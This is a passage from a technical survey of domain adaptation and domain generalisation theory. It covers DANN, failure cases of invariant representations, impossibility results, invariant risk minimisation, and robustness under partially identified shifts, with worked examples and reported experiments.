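3. The domain classifier predicts whether each example comes from the source or the target, which gives a domain loss $L_d$.
4. Training adjusts the label predictor to lower $L_y$, the domain classifier to lower $L_d$, and the encoder to lower $L_y-\mu L_d$, where the constant $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty.

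The minus sign in the last step makes the training adversarial, because it moves the encoder's weights in the direction that raises the domain classifier's loss. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) implements this with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the domain classifier. The layer leaves representations unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by $-\mu$ in the backward pass, so ordinary training software can handle the rest. After training, the engineer drops the domain classifier and applies the encoder and label predictor to the target domain.

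If the domain classifier does no better than chance, the divergence is probably small, and the label loss keeps the source error small. Neither the domain loss nor the label loss contains $\lambda$. In domain generalisation, the domain classifier can only distinguish between source domains, as in Zhang's pathology adapter, so the method does not enforce alignment with the target.

### Perfect alignment with total failure

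The encoder that maps everything to zero has a high source error, so the engineer would notice the problem. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, constructed a case where the target error is high despite a low source error.

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Uniform on $[-1,0]$ | Uniform on $[1,2]$ |
| Label is 1 when | $x>-\tfrac12$ | $x<\tfrac32$ |
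| Encoder | $z=x+1$ | $z=x-1$ |
| Representation | Uniform on $[0,1]$ | Uniform on $[0,1]$ |
| Label is 1 when | $z>\tfrac12$ | $z<\tfrac12$ |

On the raw inputs, a predictor that outputs 1 between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac32$ and 0 elsewhere makes no mistakes in either domain. The encoder maps the source input $-0.2$ and the target input $1.8$ to the same value, 0.8, but the first has label 1 and the second has label 0. Whatever a predictor outputs at 0.8 is wrong in exactly one domain. The same holds at every other value of $z$ (apart from the boundary), so

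$$R_S(h\circ e)+R_T(h\circ e)=1\quad\text{for every } h.$$

A predictor with no source error is therefore wrong on every target input.

The Ben-David bound still holds here. For interval predictors on the raw inputs, half the divergence is 1, because the domains do not overlap, and $\lambda$ is 0. After encoding, the divergence is 0 and $\lambda$ is 1, so the sum of the two terms is still 1. DANN's training reduces the divergence but does not take $\lambda$ into account. An encoder that maps target inputs to $2-x$ would align the domains just as well and also match the labels, but the source labels and unlabelled target inputs provide no basis for choosing it.

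Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) show in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* that restricting predictors from the full class to those built on a given encoder cannot increase the divergence or reduce the joint error. Every predictor built on the encoder already belongs to the full class, so the restriction leaves fewer ways for predictors to disagree and fewer chances to find an accurate one.

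Johansson and colleagues get the same failure by selecting a single variable, which may look less contrived than the folding in Zhao and colleagues' encoder. Each input has two coordinates between $-1$ and 1, and the label is 1 when the second is positive. The coordinates always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target. Each coordinate is uniformly distributed in both domains, so keeping just one of them gives a perfectly invariant representation. A classifier that uses the second coordinate can achieve zero error in both domains. One that uses the first can also achieve zero source error, by predicting 1 when that coordinate is negative, but this rule is wrong on every target input.

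### When the proportions of labels differ

In both examples half of the labels are 1 in each domain. If the proportions differ between domains, exact alignment guarantees errors. At hospitals A and B from the first section, 90% and 10% of patches contain tumour. If the representation has the same distribution at both, any predictor that uses it predicts "tumour" at the same rate $r$ at both. Its error is at least $|0.9-r|$ at A and at least $|0.1-r|$ at B, so the two errors add up to at least 0.8.

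Zhao and colleagues prove a general bound that also covers partial alignment. Let $d_{JS}$ be the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, computed with base-2 logarithms so that it lies between 0 and 1. If the label distributions are at least as far apart as the representations, then

$$R_S(h\circ e)+R_T(h\circ e)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\Big(d_{JS}\big(P_S(Y),P_T(Y)\big)-d_{JS}\big(P_S(Z),P_T(Z)\big)\Big)^2.$$

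The distributions of predicted labels in two domains cannot be further apart than the distributions of the representations used to compute them. Within each domain, the distance between the distributions of true and predicted labels is at most the square root of the error. So if the true label distributions are far apart between domains but the representation distributions are close, the square roots of the two domains' errors must add up to at least the difference between those two distances.

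For hospitals A and B with perfect alignment, this formula gives a total error of at least 0.27, which is correct but much weaker than the 0.8 from counting. On the counterexample above, it gives 0 although the total error is 1, as Zhao and colleagues point out. Equal label proportions therefore do not guarantee success.

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) notes that the lower bound applies to every algorithm. It instead proposes matching representations between domains among examples with the same label, while allowing the proportions of labels to differ. This removes the conflict, but checking the match still requires target labels or an assumption that replaces them.

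Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN on three digit-image datasets with different label proportions. In four transfer tasks, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations, then slowly declined while source accuracy kept improving. This fits the theory, but overfitting to the source could produce a similar decline.

An experiment by Johansson and colleagues is more direct because it varies the class proportions. The source was MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and the target was MNIST with more and more digit classes removed. Every target digit had counterparts in the source, so ordinary training should do well, but DANN's target error rose steadily as they removed classes. When the target was MNIST-M, in which the digits are laid over colour photographs, DANN did better than training on the source alone when few classes were missing, but no better once enough had been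 removed.

They then froze DANN's encoder and fitted a new label predictor using target labels. This predictor did almost as well as a network trained entirely on the target. The representation still contained the information needed to classify target digits, so the failure came from applying the source's label rule to it. As in the counterexample, an engineer without target labels could not have discovered this.

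### Overlapping support and lost information

Even when the source and target distributions differ a great deal, we can sometimes calculate target error from source data. Suppose 90% of source slides are pale and 10% are dark, while the target has the reverse, and pale slides otherwise look the same in both domains, as do dark ones. A predictor with an error of 0.02 on pale slides and 0.10 on dark ones has a source error of 0.028 and a target error of 0.092. We can calculate the target error from source data by giving each dark slide a weight of 9 and each pale one a weight of 1/9. An encoder that forced the two distributions to match would gain nothing here and might discard useful information.

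Johansson and colleagues build this into a bound for learned representations, assuming covariate shift on the raw inputs:

$$R_T(h\circ e)\;\le\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S\left[w(Z)\,\ell(Y,h(Z))\right]}_{\text{reweighted source loss}}+\underbrace{M\,d_{\text{supp}}}_{\text{missing support}}+\underbrace{\eta}_{\text{lost information}}.$$

The weight $w(z)$ is the ratio of target density to source density wherever the source density is at least a threshold $\varepsilon$, and 1 elsewhere. The second term is the largest possible loss $M$ times the amount by which target probability exceeds source probability in regions where the source density is below $\varepsilon$. A low threshold makes this term smaller but allows very large weights, which make estimates from finite samples vary widely.

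Consider two pairs of domains. In the first, the source covers the target completely, and in the second, it covers only part of the target. The maximum mean discrepancy, a common distance between distributions, is smaller for the second pair. The support divergence $d_{\text{supp}}$, with $\varepsilon=0.2$, is 0 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second. Ruan and colleagues later made matched support, rather than matched distributions, part of an exact condition for transfer.

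The third term, $\eta$, is the difference between the loss under the target's labels and the loss under the source's labels at the same $z$, averaged over target representations. It can be nonzero even under covariate shift on the inputs, because when several inputs share a representation, the label distribution at $z$ is an average over those inputs, and the two domains may weight them differently. In Zhao and colleagues' counterexample, for a predictor with zero source error, the reweighted source loss is 0 and no support is missing, so $\eta$ is 1 and accounts for the whole target error.

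If the encoder is invertible, $\eta$ is zero because no two inputs share a representation. But an invertible encoder cannot create overlap where the inputs have none. Johansson and colleagues suggest penalising encoders when the input cannot be reconstructed from the representation, because they conjecture that $\eta$ is larger for less invertible encoders. This may help in practice, but $\eta$ cannot be observed without target labels.

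### What no adaptation algorithm can do

A better training objective cannot remove the difficulty entirely. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) examines three assumptions: the input distributions are similar, some predictor in the class has low error on both domains, and covariate shift holds. The Ben-David bound shows that the first two together are sufficient for adaptation to succeed. The impossibility theorems show that covariate shift and only one of the first two are not sufficient for any algorithm without target labels.

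In the two-coordinate example, the source and target inputs are not similar. The rules "1 when the second coordinate is positive" and "1 when the first is negative" agree on every source input and disagree on every target input. Whichever rule is true applies in both domains, so covariate shift holds and the joint error is zero. The learner receives the same data in either case, so its target error is at least 0.5 under one of the rules, as with the label-reversed copy in the previous section.

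Suppose the inputs are similar but the joint error may be large. For example, a million numbered points lie on a line, with the even ones in the source and the odd ones in the target, and the predictors are thresholds. Any two thresholds disagree on a stretch of the line that contains almost equally many even and odd points, so the divergence is close to zero. Covariate shift holds trivially because no input occurs in both domains. If every source label is 1, the target labels could all be 1 or all be 0, and the learner could not tell which from any data available to it.

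Reweighting the source data to resemble the target can also increase target error. Ben-David and colleagues prove that there are pairs of tasks with indistinguishable training data where reweighting greatly improves the result in one task and badly worsens it in the other.

A stronger form of similarity does give a guarantee, as the mild covariate shift in the previous section did. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, an overview by Ben-David (2012), considers covariate shift where every input is at least $C$ times as probable in the source as in the target. Then $R_T(h)\le R_S(h)/C$, and the learner needs no target data. But if $C=0.1$ and label noise keeps the source error at 0.2 or above, the bound is at least 2, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

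The guarantee depends on reaching a low source error. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) studies a learner that instead knows a very simple class (VC dimension 1) containing a perfect predictor for the target. Even with covariate shift and $C\ge0.5$, some such classes require a total of at least $\sqrt{(1-2(\varepsilon+\delta))N}$ source and target examples, where $N$ is the number of possible inputs, $\varepsilon$ the permitted error and $\delta$ the permitted probability of failure. For a trillion possible inputs and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.05$, that is about 890,000 examples. Most of them can be unlabelled target inputs, which are often easy to collect, so target data can be valuable even without labels.

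### When alignment helps anyway

These results do not show that alignment usually fails. Ben-David and colleagues call a small joint error the most relevant case for adaptation, and assuming one is reasonable in many applications. People can read a digit on a plain background and on a photograph, so some predictor works for both. If an encoder preserves the features that predictor uses, lowering the divergence tightens the bound.

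MNIST and MNIST-M have essentially no images in common, since one is grey and the other in full colour. According to Johansson and colleagues, earlier studies of transfer from MNIST to MNIST-M reached more than 55% accuracy on the target with source data alone, more than 80% with unlabelled target images added, and more than 95% with target labels. Johansson and colleagues take these results as support for the view that an invariant representation exists that predicts the label well in both domains. However, DANN's developers reported that it failed on the transfer from MNIST to SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, although that task also involves recognising digits.

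The researchers could tell these cases apart only because they had target labels for testing. An engineer with a representative set of target labels can measure the target error directly and doesn't need the bound. Without target labels, the engineer has to justify relying on alignment with knowledge of the task, for example that the new scanner changes colours but not the shapes of cells.

### A bound for invariance and augmentation together

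Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Invariance and Diversity*, apply this kind of analysis to domain generalisation with several sources. They divide a representation's features into three groups. Invariant features have the same distribution in every source and every possible target. Spurious invariant features have the same distribution in every source but a different one in some target. Variant features already differ between sources. Wang and colleagues assume that the labels depend only on the invariant features, and claim that the target risk is then at most the weighted average of the source risks plus a constant times a sum of four other terms.

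| Term | What it measures | Data needed to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Source risk | Average loss on the sources | Labelled source data |
| Target distance | Distance of the target's variant features from a reference set built around the sources | Target inputs |
| Source distance | Largest difference between two sources in the variant features | Source inputs |
| Diversity term | Reliance on spurious invariant features, times the largest gap $B$ between their source and target densities | Target inputs |
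| Labelling difference | How far the rules for labelling differ between sources and target | Target labels |

Aligning the sources removes the features that vary between them, which eliminates the two distance terms. Domain augmentation, which generates training examples in new styles, can expose a spurious feature by making it vary during training, which reduces the diversity term. Wang and colleagues conclude that alignment and augmentation complement each other.

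They tested this on PACS, OfficeHome and Digits-DG, a collection of four datasets of digits. They used MixStyle for augmentation, which blends the style statistics of images from different domains inside the network. They counted each pair of blended sources as one new domain, so three sources could become four or six. The table shows average accuracy on the domain left out.

| Training domains | Digits-DG | PACS | OfficeHome |
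|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (no augmentation) | 62.3% | 75.1% | 61.9% |
| 4 | 71.9% | 77.0% | 62.0% |
| 6 | 78.1% | 79.3% | 62.8% |

The gains are large for digits and very small for OfficeHome. In a second experiment, the researchers added a penalty on the distance between the sources' representations. For most target domains, combining this penalty with MixStyle gave a smaller gap between target error and source training error than either method alone. This gap is a questionable measure of success, because a method can shrink it by doing worse on the training data. When photographs were the target in PACS, alignment raised both the gap and the training error, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it destroyed information about the classes.

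The bound still includes an unobservable term, the labelling difference, which requires target labels. This term vanishes only under covariate shift in the representation, an assumption that fails in Zhao and colleagues' counterexample. The proposed estimate of $B$ uses target samples and assumes that someone has already separated the spurious features from the rest. Aligning the sources does not remove the dependence on the target either. Once the sources match, any remaining feature whose distribution changes in the target counts as spurious, so its contribution to the bound moves to the diversity term.

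The theorem also fails on the paper's own illustration, where the task is to tell circles from squares. In the sources all circles are blue and all squares are red, and in the target the colours are reversed. A predictor that uses only colour has no source error and is wrong on every target image. Background texture varies between domains, but alignment removes it, so the distance terms are zero. The labelling difference is zero because shape determines the label in every domain. Half of the images are blue in every domain, so the distribution of colour by itself does not change and $B$ is also zero. The bound therefore gives a target risk of zero when the true risk is 1. The proof mistakenly replaces the difference between joint distributions of features with differences within each group, which misses any change in how shape and colour occur together.

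## What several training domains can identify

In the example of circles and squares, no method could have learned from the sources that colour is unreliable, because every circle in them is blue. If instead 80% of circles and 20% of squares were blue in one source, and 90% of circles and 10% of squares were blue in another, the probability that a blue shape is a circle would differ between the sources, even though the distribution of colour would be the same in both.

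A second kind of invariance requires the relation between representation and label to be the same in every training domain, but does not restrict the distribution of the representation. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) defines this to mean that a single predictor $h$ on top of the encoder $e$ is optimal in every training domain. For squared error and the usual classification loss, the optimal $h$ depends only on the average label at each $z$, so $\mathbb{E}_d[Y\mid Z=z]$ must be the same in all training domains where $z$ occurs. A feature that determines whether a patch contains tumour satisfies this condition even when hospitals have different tumour rates.

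### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for the predictor with the lowest training risk among those that meet this condition:

$$\min_{e,\,h}\;\sum_{d} R_d(h\circ e)\quad\text{subject to}\quad h\in\arg\min_{h'} R_d(h'\circ e)\ \text{ for every training domain } d.$$

Without the constraint, this is ordinary training. With it, the problem is hard to solve, because checking any one encoder means solving a separate optimisation problem in each domain. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose a practical version, IRMv1. It treats the whole network $f$ as the representation and fixes the last step as multiplication by 1:

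$$\min_f\;\sum_d\left[R_d(f)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}R_d(w f)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right].$$

If multiplying every output by 0.9 or 1.1 would lower the risk in some domain, multiplying by 1 is not optimal there, so the slope is nonzero and the penalty is positive.

One of their examples is small enough to solve by hand. $X_1$ has mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, $Y$ equals $X_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and $X_2$ equals $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. The two training domains have $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$. The best predictor from both variables gives $X_2$ a weight of 0.91 in one domain and 0.95 in the other, while the best predictor from $X_1$ alone is $X_1$ itself in both. For a predictor $aX_1+bX_2$, the slope is

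$$2\left[\sigma^2\,(a^2+2ab+2b^2-a-2b)+b^2\right].$$

This is zero for both values of $\sigma^2$ only if $b=0$ and $a$ is 0 or 1. Always predicting zero ($a=0$) has twice the training risk of predicting $X_1$ ($a=1$), so two domains are enough for IRMv1 with a strong penalty to select $X_1$. If a new domain fixed $X_2$ at a million, this predictor would be unaffected, while one with a weight of 0.91 on $X_2$ would be wrong by about 910,000.

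Other methods fail on this example. Min-max training still gives $X_2$ a large weight, because the best predictor for any mixture of the two domains does too. Matching distributions would penalise $X_1$, whose variance differs between the domains. V-REx would also penalise the right predictor, because its risk is 10 in one domain and 20 in the other.

### The ColoredMNIST experiment

Arjovsky and colleagues built ColoredMNIST to test IRMv1 on a neural network. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They then chose each digit's colour to match the resulting label in most training examples but in only 10% of target examples. Colour alone predicts 85% of the training labels.

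| Method | Training accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

IRMv1 lost about 17 points of training accuracy and came within about six points of the network trained without colour. Matching distributions would not remove colour here, since about half of the digits are red in every domain. Arjovsky and colleagues note that matching representations among examples with the same label could also solve this task. Digit shapes and label proportions happen to be the same across these domains, but that approach would fail if the mix of digits changed.

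IRMv1 checks only the scale of the output, which is a much weaker test than the original condition. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes experiments on variants of ColoredMNIST where colour, not shape, is the reliable feature. IRMv1's failures were easiest to see in those variants.

### How many domains a linear encoder needs

In the regression example, two domains gave two equations for two unknown weights, but real inputs have many more features. For linear regression with $d$ inputs and an encoder of rank $r$ (one that keeps $r$ independent combinations of the inputs), Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance across roughly $d-r+d/r$ training domains implies invariance across all domains. With 100 inputs, that means about 100 domains for a rank of 10 and 52 for a rank of 50.

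The domains must also differ enough for each to rule out something that the others do not. Two random halves of one dataset follow the same distribution, so they count as a single domain. Splitting a dataset by a variable creates differences, but it can destroy the invariant relation. For example, if we split patches by diagnosis, every patch in one "domain" contains tumour and none in the other does, whatever the cells look like.

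Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found an exact threshold for a model of classification. Each label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Given $y$, the invariant features are normally distributed around $y\mu$, with the same $\mu$ in every domain. Another $m$ features are normally distributed around $y\mu_d$, where $\mu_d$ changes between domains. The learner sees a linear mixture of all these features and has unlimited data from each training domain.

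With more than $m$ training domains, the solution to IRM uses only the invariant features, except in degenerate cases. With $m$ or fewer domains, if the vectors $\mu_d$ are linearly independent, the solution also uses changing features, because this lowers the training risk while still satisfying the constraint.

Suppose there are two training hospitals and two changing features, each with variance 1. For tumour patches, the features have means $(2,1)$ at one hospital and $(1,2)$ at the other, with the signs reversed for normal patches. Each feature's relationship to the label differs between the hospitals, but the sum of the features has mean $3$ for tumour patches and $-3$ for normal patches at both. The same rule for classifying patches by this sum is therefore optimal at both hospitals.

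If half of the patches contain tumour, predicting tumour when the sum is positive is right 98% of the time. A single invariant feature with mean 1 and variance 1 gives only 84% accuracy. Combining the two raises accuracy to 99% and still satisfies the IRM constraint. At a third hospital, where the means are $(-1,-1)$, the combined predictor is right about 20% of the time. Training on another hospital where the sum has a different mean would have exposed the problem.

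ColoredMNIST has two training domains and one changing feature, so IRMv1's success there is consistent with the threshold, although the networks used are not linear. No DomainBed dataset has more than six domains, and photographs and drawings probably differ in far more than six features. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect the changing features to outnumber the training domains in most complex data.

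### Non-linear encoders and distant targets

A non-linear encoder can treat different regions of the input space differently. Rosenfeld and colleagues use this to construct a predictor that looks invariant in training but relies on changing features in the target domain. In the space of the changing features, they centre a ball on each cluster of training data, large enough to contain nearly the whole cluster. The encoder keeps only the invariant features inside the balls and all features outside them, where the predictor behaves like one from ordinary training.

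With 1,000 changing features of variance 1, a typical training point lies about 32 units from the centre of its cluster. The theorem implies that balls of radius 39 around the cluster centres miss at most about three training points in 100 trillion. The IRM penalty is then so small that no one could distinguish this predictor from a truly invariant one using any realistic dataset. But if a new hospital's clusters are centred 50 units from every training centre, its points typically lie about 59 units from the training centres, outside all the balls. The predictor then uses the changing features on nearly every patch. If their relation to the label also reverses strongly enough, the error rate can exceed 97%.

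The same construction works against several related objectives, including the variance penalty in V-REx. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM does not fundamentally improve on ERM in this setting. But the theorem only shows that a bad predictor with a very low penalty exists, not that training a neural network would find it. The construction is artificial, since the network would have to learn where the training data end and change its behaviour there. Still, the theorem rules out a guarantee based only on a small penalty and a low training risk.

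### Overlapping support and the information bottleneck

In ColoredMNIST, colour contains information about the label that shape does not, because the colour depends on the label after the random flips. In many labelled image datasets, the invariant features contain all the available information about the label. For example, a pathologist labels a patch by looking at the cells, so once we know what the cells look like, the stain adds no information about the label. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) calls such invariant features fully informative. It shows that both ERM and IRM can still fail in this case, even though the invariant features alone give the best possible predictions.

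The invariant features themselves can take new values in the target. Suppose that a patch contains tumour when its average nucleus size exceeds some threshold, and that this size is below 4 or above 6 in every training patch. Thresholds of 4.5 and 5.5 fit the training data equally well but classify a patch at 5 differently. Ahuja and colleagues prove more generally that, in linear classification, if the training values of the invariant features are bounded and leave a gap around the true boundary, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the lowest possible worst-case risk unless the target's values are restricted. They therefore assume that the invariant features take no values in the target that were not seen in training. Linear regression doesn't need this assumption, because once the slope is known, the line extends to any input.

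Even with this assumption, irrelevant features can cause errors. Suppose that in training $X_1$ and $X_2$ are each 0 or 1, the label equals $X_1$, and $X_2$ agrees with $X_1$ at a rate that varies between domains. The rule "predict 1 if $X_1+0.5X_2\ge0.75$" is correct for all four combinations, so it has zero error in every training domain, however many there are, and the IRM constraint cannot exclude it. But if $X_2$ takes the value 2 in a new domain, the rule wrongly predicts 1 when $X_1=0$. ERM and IRM both succeed, even with a rule that uses $X_2$, if every combination of values in the target also occurs in training.

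Ahuja and colleagues fix this with an information bottleneck, which penalises the entropy of the representation (how much information it takes to specify its value). Unlike a domain bottleneck, it can be applied without knowing which domain each example came from. In the example, keeping both variables gives an entropy of about 1.02, while keeping either one alone gives 0.69. Only $X_1$ allows perfect predictions on its own, so the bottleneck selects it.

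The bottleneck can also select the wrong feature. Suppose the label depends on two invariant binary features together, with some noise, while an unreliable binary feature predicts the label better than the pair does in every training domain. The unreliable feature also has lower entropy than the pair, so a bottleneck alone would select it. The IRM constraint excludes it if its relation to the label changes between domains.

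Ahuja and colleagues therefore combine the IRM constraint with entropy minimisation. Among predictors that satisfy the constraint and have a training risk below a threshold, their method chooses the one with the lowest entropy. They prove that it succeeds in two linear settings.

- Classification with fully informative invariant features, whose target values all occur in training and leave a gap around the boundary. In training, the irrelevant features must be a linear function of the invariant ones plus independent noise. Using them adds that noise to the output and raises its entropy without improving the predictions. ERM and IRM fail here without the bottleneck.
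- Regression in which the other features contain extra information about the label, with more than $2d$ sufficiently different training domains for $d$ inputs. IRM already succeeds here, and the bottleneck does no harm. ERM fails with or without it.

In practice, the method penalises the variance of the network's output instead of entropy. The table shows target accuracy on the original ColoredMNIST and on a version in which shape is fully informative.

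| Training method | Shape fully informative | Original ColoredMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 60.3% | 16.8% |
| ERM with bottleneck | 71.8% | 50.2% |
| IRM | 61.5% | 67.0% |
| IRM with bottleneck | 71.8% | 67.7% |

The theory predicts this pattern. On the original version, the bottleneck raised ERM only to the level of guessing. The combination was less reliable on a synthetic linear task with fully informative features. Its error rate was 0.00 with three training domains but 0.43 with six, while ERM with the bottleneck stayed at 0.02 or below. In theory, more domains should not hurt, so the penalties used in practice, or their tuning, probably caused the errors.

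### When the training domains leave the robust risk undetermined

Most of this work asks whether the training domains determine the right predictor. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, instead ask how well any method can do when they do not. They study regression with squared error, where each domain $d$ adds its own random shift $A_d$ to the inputs:

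$$X_d=A_d+\eta,\qquad Y_d=\beta^{*\top}X_d+\xi.$$

The coefficients $\beta^*$ and the distribution of the noise $(\eta,\xi)$ are the same in every domain. The shift is independent of the noise, but $\eta$ and $\xi$ may be correlated, for example because a hidden factor affects both. One training domain, the reference, has no shift.

The engineer specifies a matrix $M$ that limits the mean squared size of the target's shift in every direction. The robust risk of a linear predictor $\beta$ is its worst-case risk over all targets within this limit. The prediction error is $(\beta^*-\beta)^\top(A+\eta)+\xi$. Squaring it, averaging and taking the largest allowed shift gives

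$$R_{\text{rob}}(\beta)=(\beta^*-\beta)^\top(M+\Sigma_\eta)(\beta^*-\beta)+2(\beta^*-\beta)^\top\Sigma_{\eta\xi}+\sigma_\xi^2,$$

where $\Sigma_\eta$ is the covariance matrix of $\eta$, $\Sigma_{\eta\xi}$ is its covariance with $\xi$ and $\sigma_\xi^2$ is the variance of $\xi$. The predictor with the lowest robust risk is

$$\beta_{\text{rob}}=\beta^*+(M+\Sigma_\eta)^{-1}\Sigma_{\eta\xi}.$$

For small shifts, this predictor exploits the correlation between the noise terms. As the allowed shifts grow in every direction, it approaches $\beta^*$.

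To use these formulas, we need to know $\beta^*$. Comparing a training domain with the reference gives

$$\mathbb{E}_d[XY]-\mathbb{E}_0[XY]=\mathbb{E}[A_dA_d^\top]\,\beta^*.$$

This equation gives no information about $\beta^*$ in directions where $A_d$ is always zero, so the training data determine $\beta^*$ only along directions in which some training domain shifts. A domain that shifts every example by the same amount adds at most one direction. A single domain whose shifts vary randomly in all directions determines $\beta^*$ completely, so in this model the number of domains matters less than the directions in which they shift.

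### An example with one unseen direction

Suppose two inputs have uncorrelated noise terms $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$, each with variance 1. In the reference domain, the best linear predictor is $1.5X_1+X_2$, with an error variance of 1. In the only other training domain, the averages of $X_1$ and $Y$ are both 3 higher, and $X_2$ is unchanged. The coefficient of $X_1$ in $\beta^*$ must therefore be 1, and the other 0.5 of its weight in the reference domain comes from correlation between $\eta_1$ and the noise in $Y$.

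The coefficient $b$ of $X_2$ in $\beta^*$ remains unknown. It could be 1, so that raising $X_2$ by one unit raises $Y$ by one, or 0, so that $X_2$ has no effect on $Y$ and the two vary together only because of a hidden factor. Even $b=-1$ fits the data if the hidden factor is strong enough. More examples from the same two domains would not distinguish these cases.

If only $X_1$ shifts in the target, not knowing $b$ does no harm. With a mean squared shift of up to 9, the best weight on $X_1$ is $1+0.5/(9+1)=1.05$, and the best weight on $X_2$ is 1 whatever the value of $b$.

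If $X_2$ can also shift, with a mean squared shift of up to $s$, a weight of $\beta_2$ on $X_2$ adds up to $s(b-\beta_2)^2$ to the risk. The robust risk then depends on the unknown $b$, so the training data only narrow it down to a range. To get a finite worst case, the engineer has to assume a limit on the size of $\beta^*$. Suppose this limit implies that $b$ lies between $-1$ and 1. The part of the worst-case risk that depends on $\beta_2$ is then

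$$(1-\beta_2)^2+s\,(1+|\beta_2|)^2.$$

The first term is the risk added in the reference domain by using a weight other than 1, and the second is the most risk the shift can add. The sum is smallest at $\beta_2=(1-s)/(1+s)$ when $s$ is below 1, and at $\beta_2=0$ otherwise.

| Largest mean squared shift of $X_2$ | Risk with $\beta_2=1$ | Risk with $\beta_2=0$ | Lowest achievable | Best $\beta_2$ |
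|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 1.10 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 4 | 16.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0 |

Unlabelled inputs from the target would show how much $X_2$ shifts, and so which row of the table applies, but they would not reveal $b$. One more training domain in which $X_2$ shifts would reveal $b$.

### The minimax quantity and existing methods

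Kostin and colleagues define the best achievable robustness in the same way for any number of inputs. Let $\Theta$ be the set of all parameter values $\theta$ (coefficients and noise covariances) that are consistent with the training distributions. The minimax quantity is

$$\mathfrak{M}=\min_\beta\;\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\;R_{\text{rob}}(\beta;\theta).$$

It is a limit on every algorithm, even with unlimited data from the training domains. Suppose the target can shift by a mean square of up to $s$ in each of several unseen directions. Then the worst-case risk of a predictor $\beta$ has three parts:

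$$\underbrace{R_0(\beta)}_{\text{reference risk}}+\underbrace{(\beta^*_S-\beta)^\top M_S(\beta^*_S-\beta)}_{\text{shifts in seen directions}}+\underbrace{s\,\big(K+\|\beta_U\|\big)^2}_{\text{shifts in unseen directions}}.$$

Here $\beta^*_S$ is the part of $\beta^*$ that the training domains determine, $M_S$ limits the shifts in seen directions, $\beta_U$ is the part of the predictor in the unseen directions, and $K$ is the largest possible size of the undetermined part of $\beta^*$. In the example, $K=1$ and $\|\beta_U\|=|\beta_2|$.

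Existing methods leave out the last term. Anchor regression, for instance, minimises the robust risk over shifts that may be larger than those in training but have the same directions. In the example, both anchor regression and ordinary least squares (ERM with squared error) give $X_2$ a weight of 1, because $X_2$ never shifts in training. Their worst-case risk therefore grows by 4 for each unit of $s$. The best achievable risk grows by only 1 per unit once $s$ exceeds 1, because the best predictor then ignores $X_2$.

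Similarly, in the general case, when shifts in unseen directions are large, the best predictor gives those directions no weight, and its risk grows at a rate of $K^2$. Anchor regression and least squares have a higher rate whenever they give those directions any weight. When unseen shifts are very small, anchor regression is close to optimal. But even the best predictor's risk grows without limit as $s$ increases, because no choice of $\beta$ removes $K$.

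The guarantee depends on the limits the engineer chooses for $\beta^*$ and for the target's shift, neither of which the engineer can confirm from the training data. The model also assumes linear relations and no direct interventions on $Y$ or the hidden factor.

### A test on gene expression

Kostin and colleagues tested their method on measurements of gene activity in individual cells, where these assumptions need not hold. The dataset covers 162,751 cells and 622 genes. It includes 10,691 cells without intervention and groups of cells in which researchers suppressed a single gene with CRISPR interference. These groups serve as real domains with known differences.

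Each of 28 genes that are always active in the cells without intervention served in turn as the target variable. The inputs were the three genes most strongly correlated with the target, so each task had three interventions, one for each input. Each training set combined the cells without intervention with 20 cells from one of the three interventions, which gave 84 training sets across the 28 genes.

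In the test sets, 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the cells came from the two interventions that were absent from training. The researchers also varied the strength of the shift. For a weak shift, they used only the 10% of cells in which the suppressed gene's activity was closest to its normal average, and for stronger shifts they included up to 90%.

They compared their predictor with least squares, anchor regression, DRIG and invariant causal prediction. DRIG is a relative of anchor regression that also uses changes in variance. Invariant causal prediction looks for a set of inputs whose prediction errors have the same distribution in every domain. When all test cells came from the intervention seen in training, anchor regression and DRIG had the lowest mean squared error. When 33% or more came from unseen interventions, both did worse than least squares, and the new predictor did best. Its advantage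 grew with the share of unseen interventions. As shifts became stronger, its error stayed fairly stable, while the errors of the earlier invariance methods rose significantly.

The ranking therefore reversed when the directions of the shift changed, as the theory predicts. The new predictor's advantage is harder to interpret because the comparison did not include ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks all weights. The new predictor shrinks the weights on inputs that did not shift in training, and some of its gain may come from shrinkage in general rather than from shrinking those weights in particular.

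## The exact condition for transfer from any source domain

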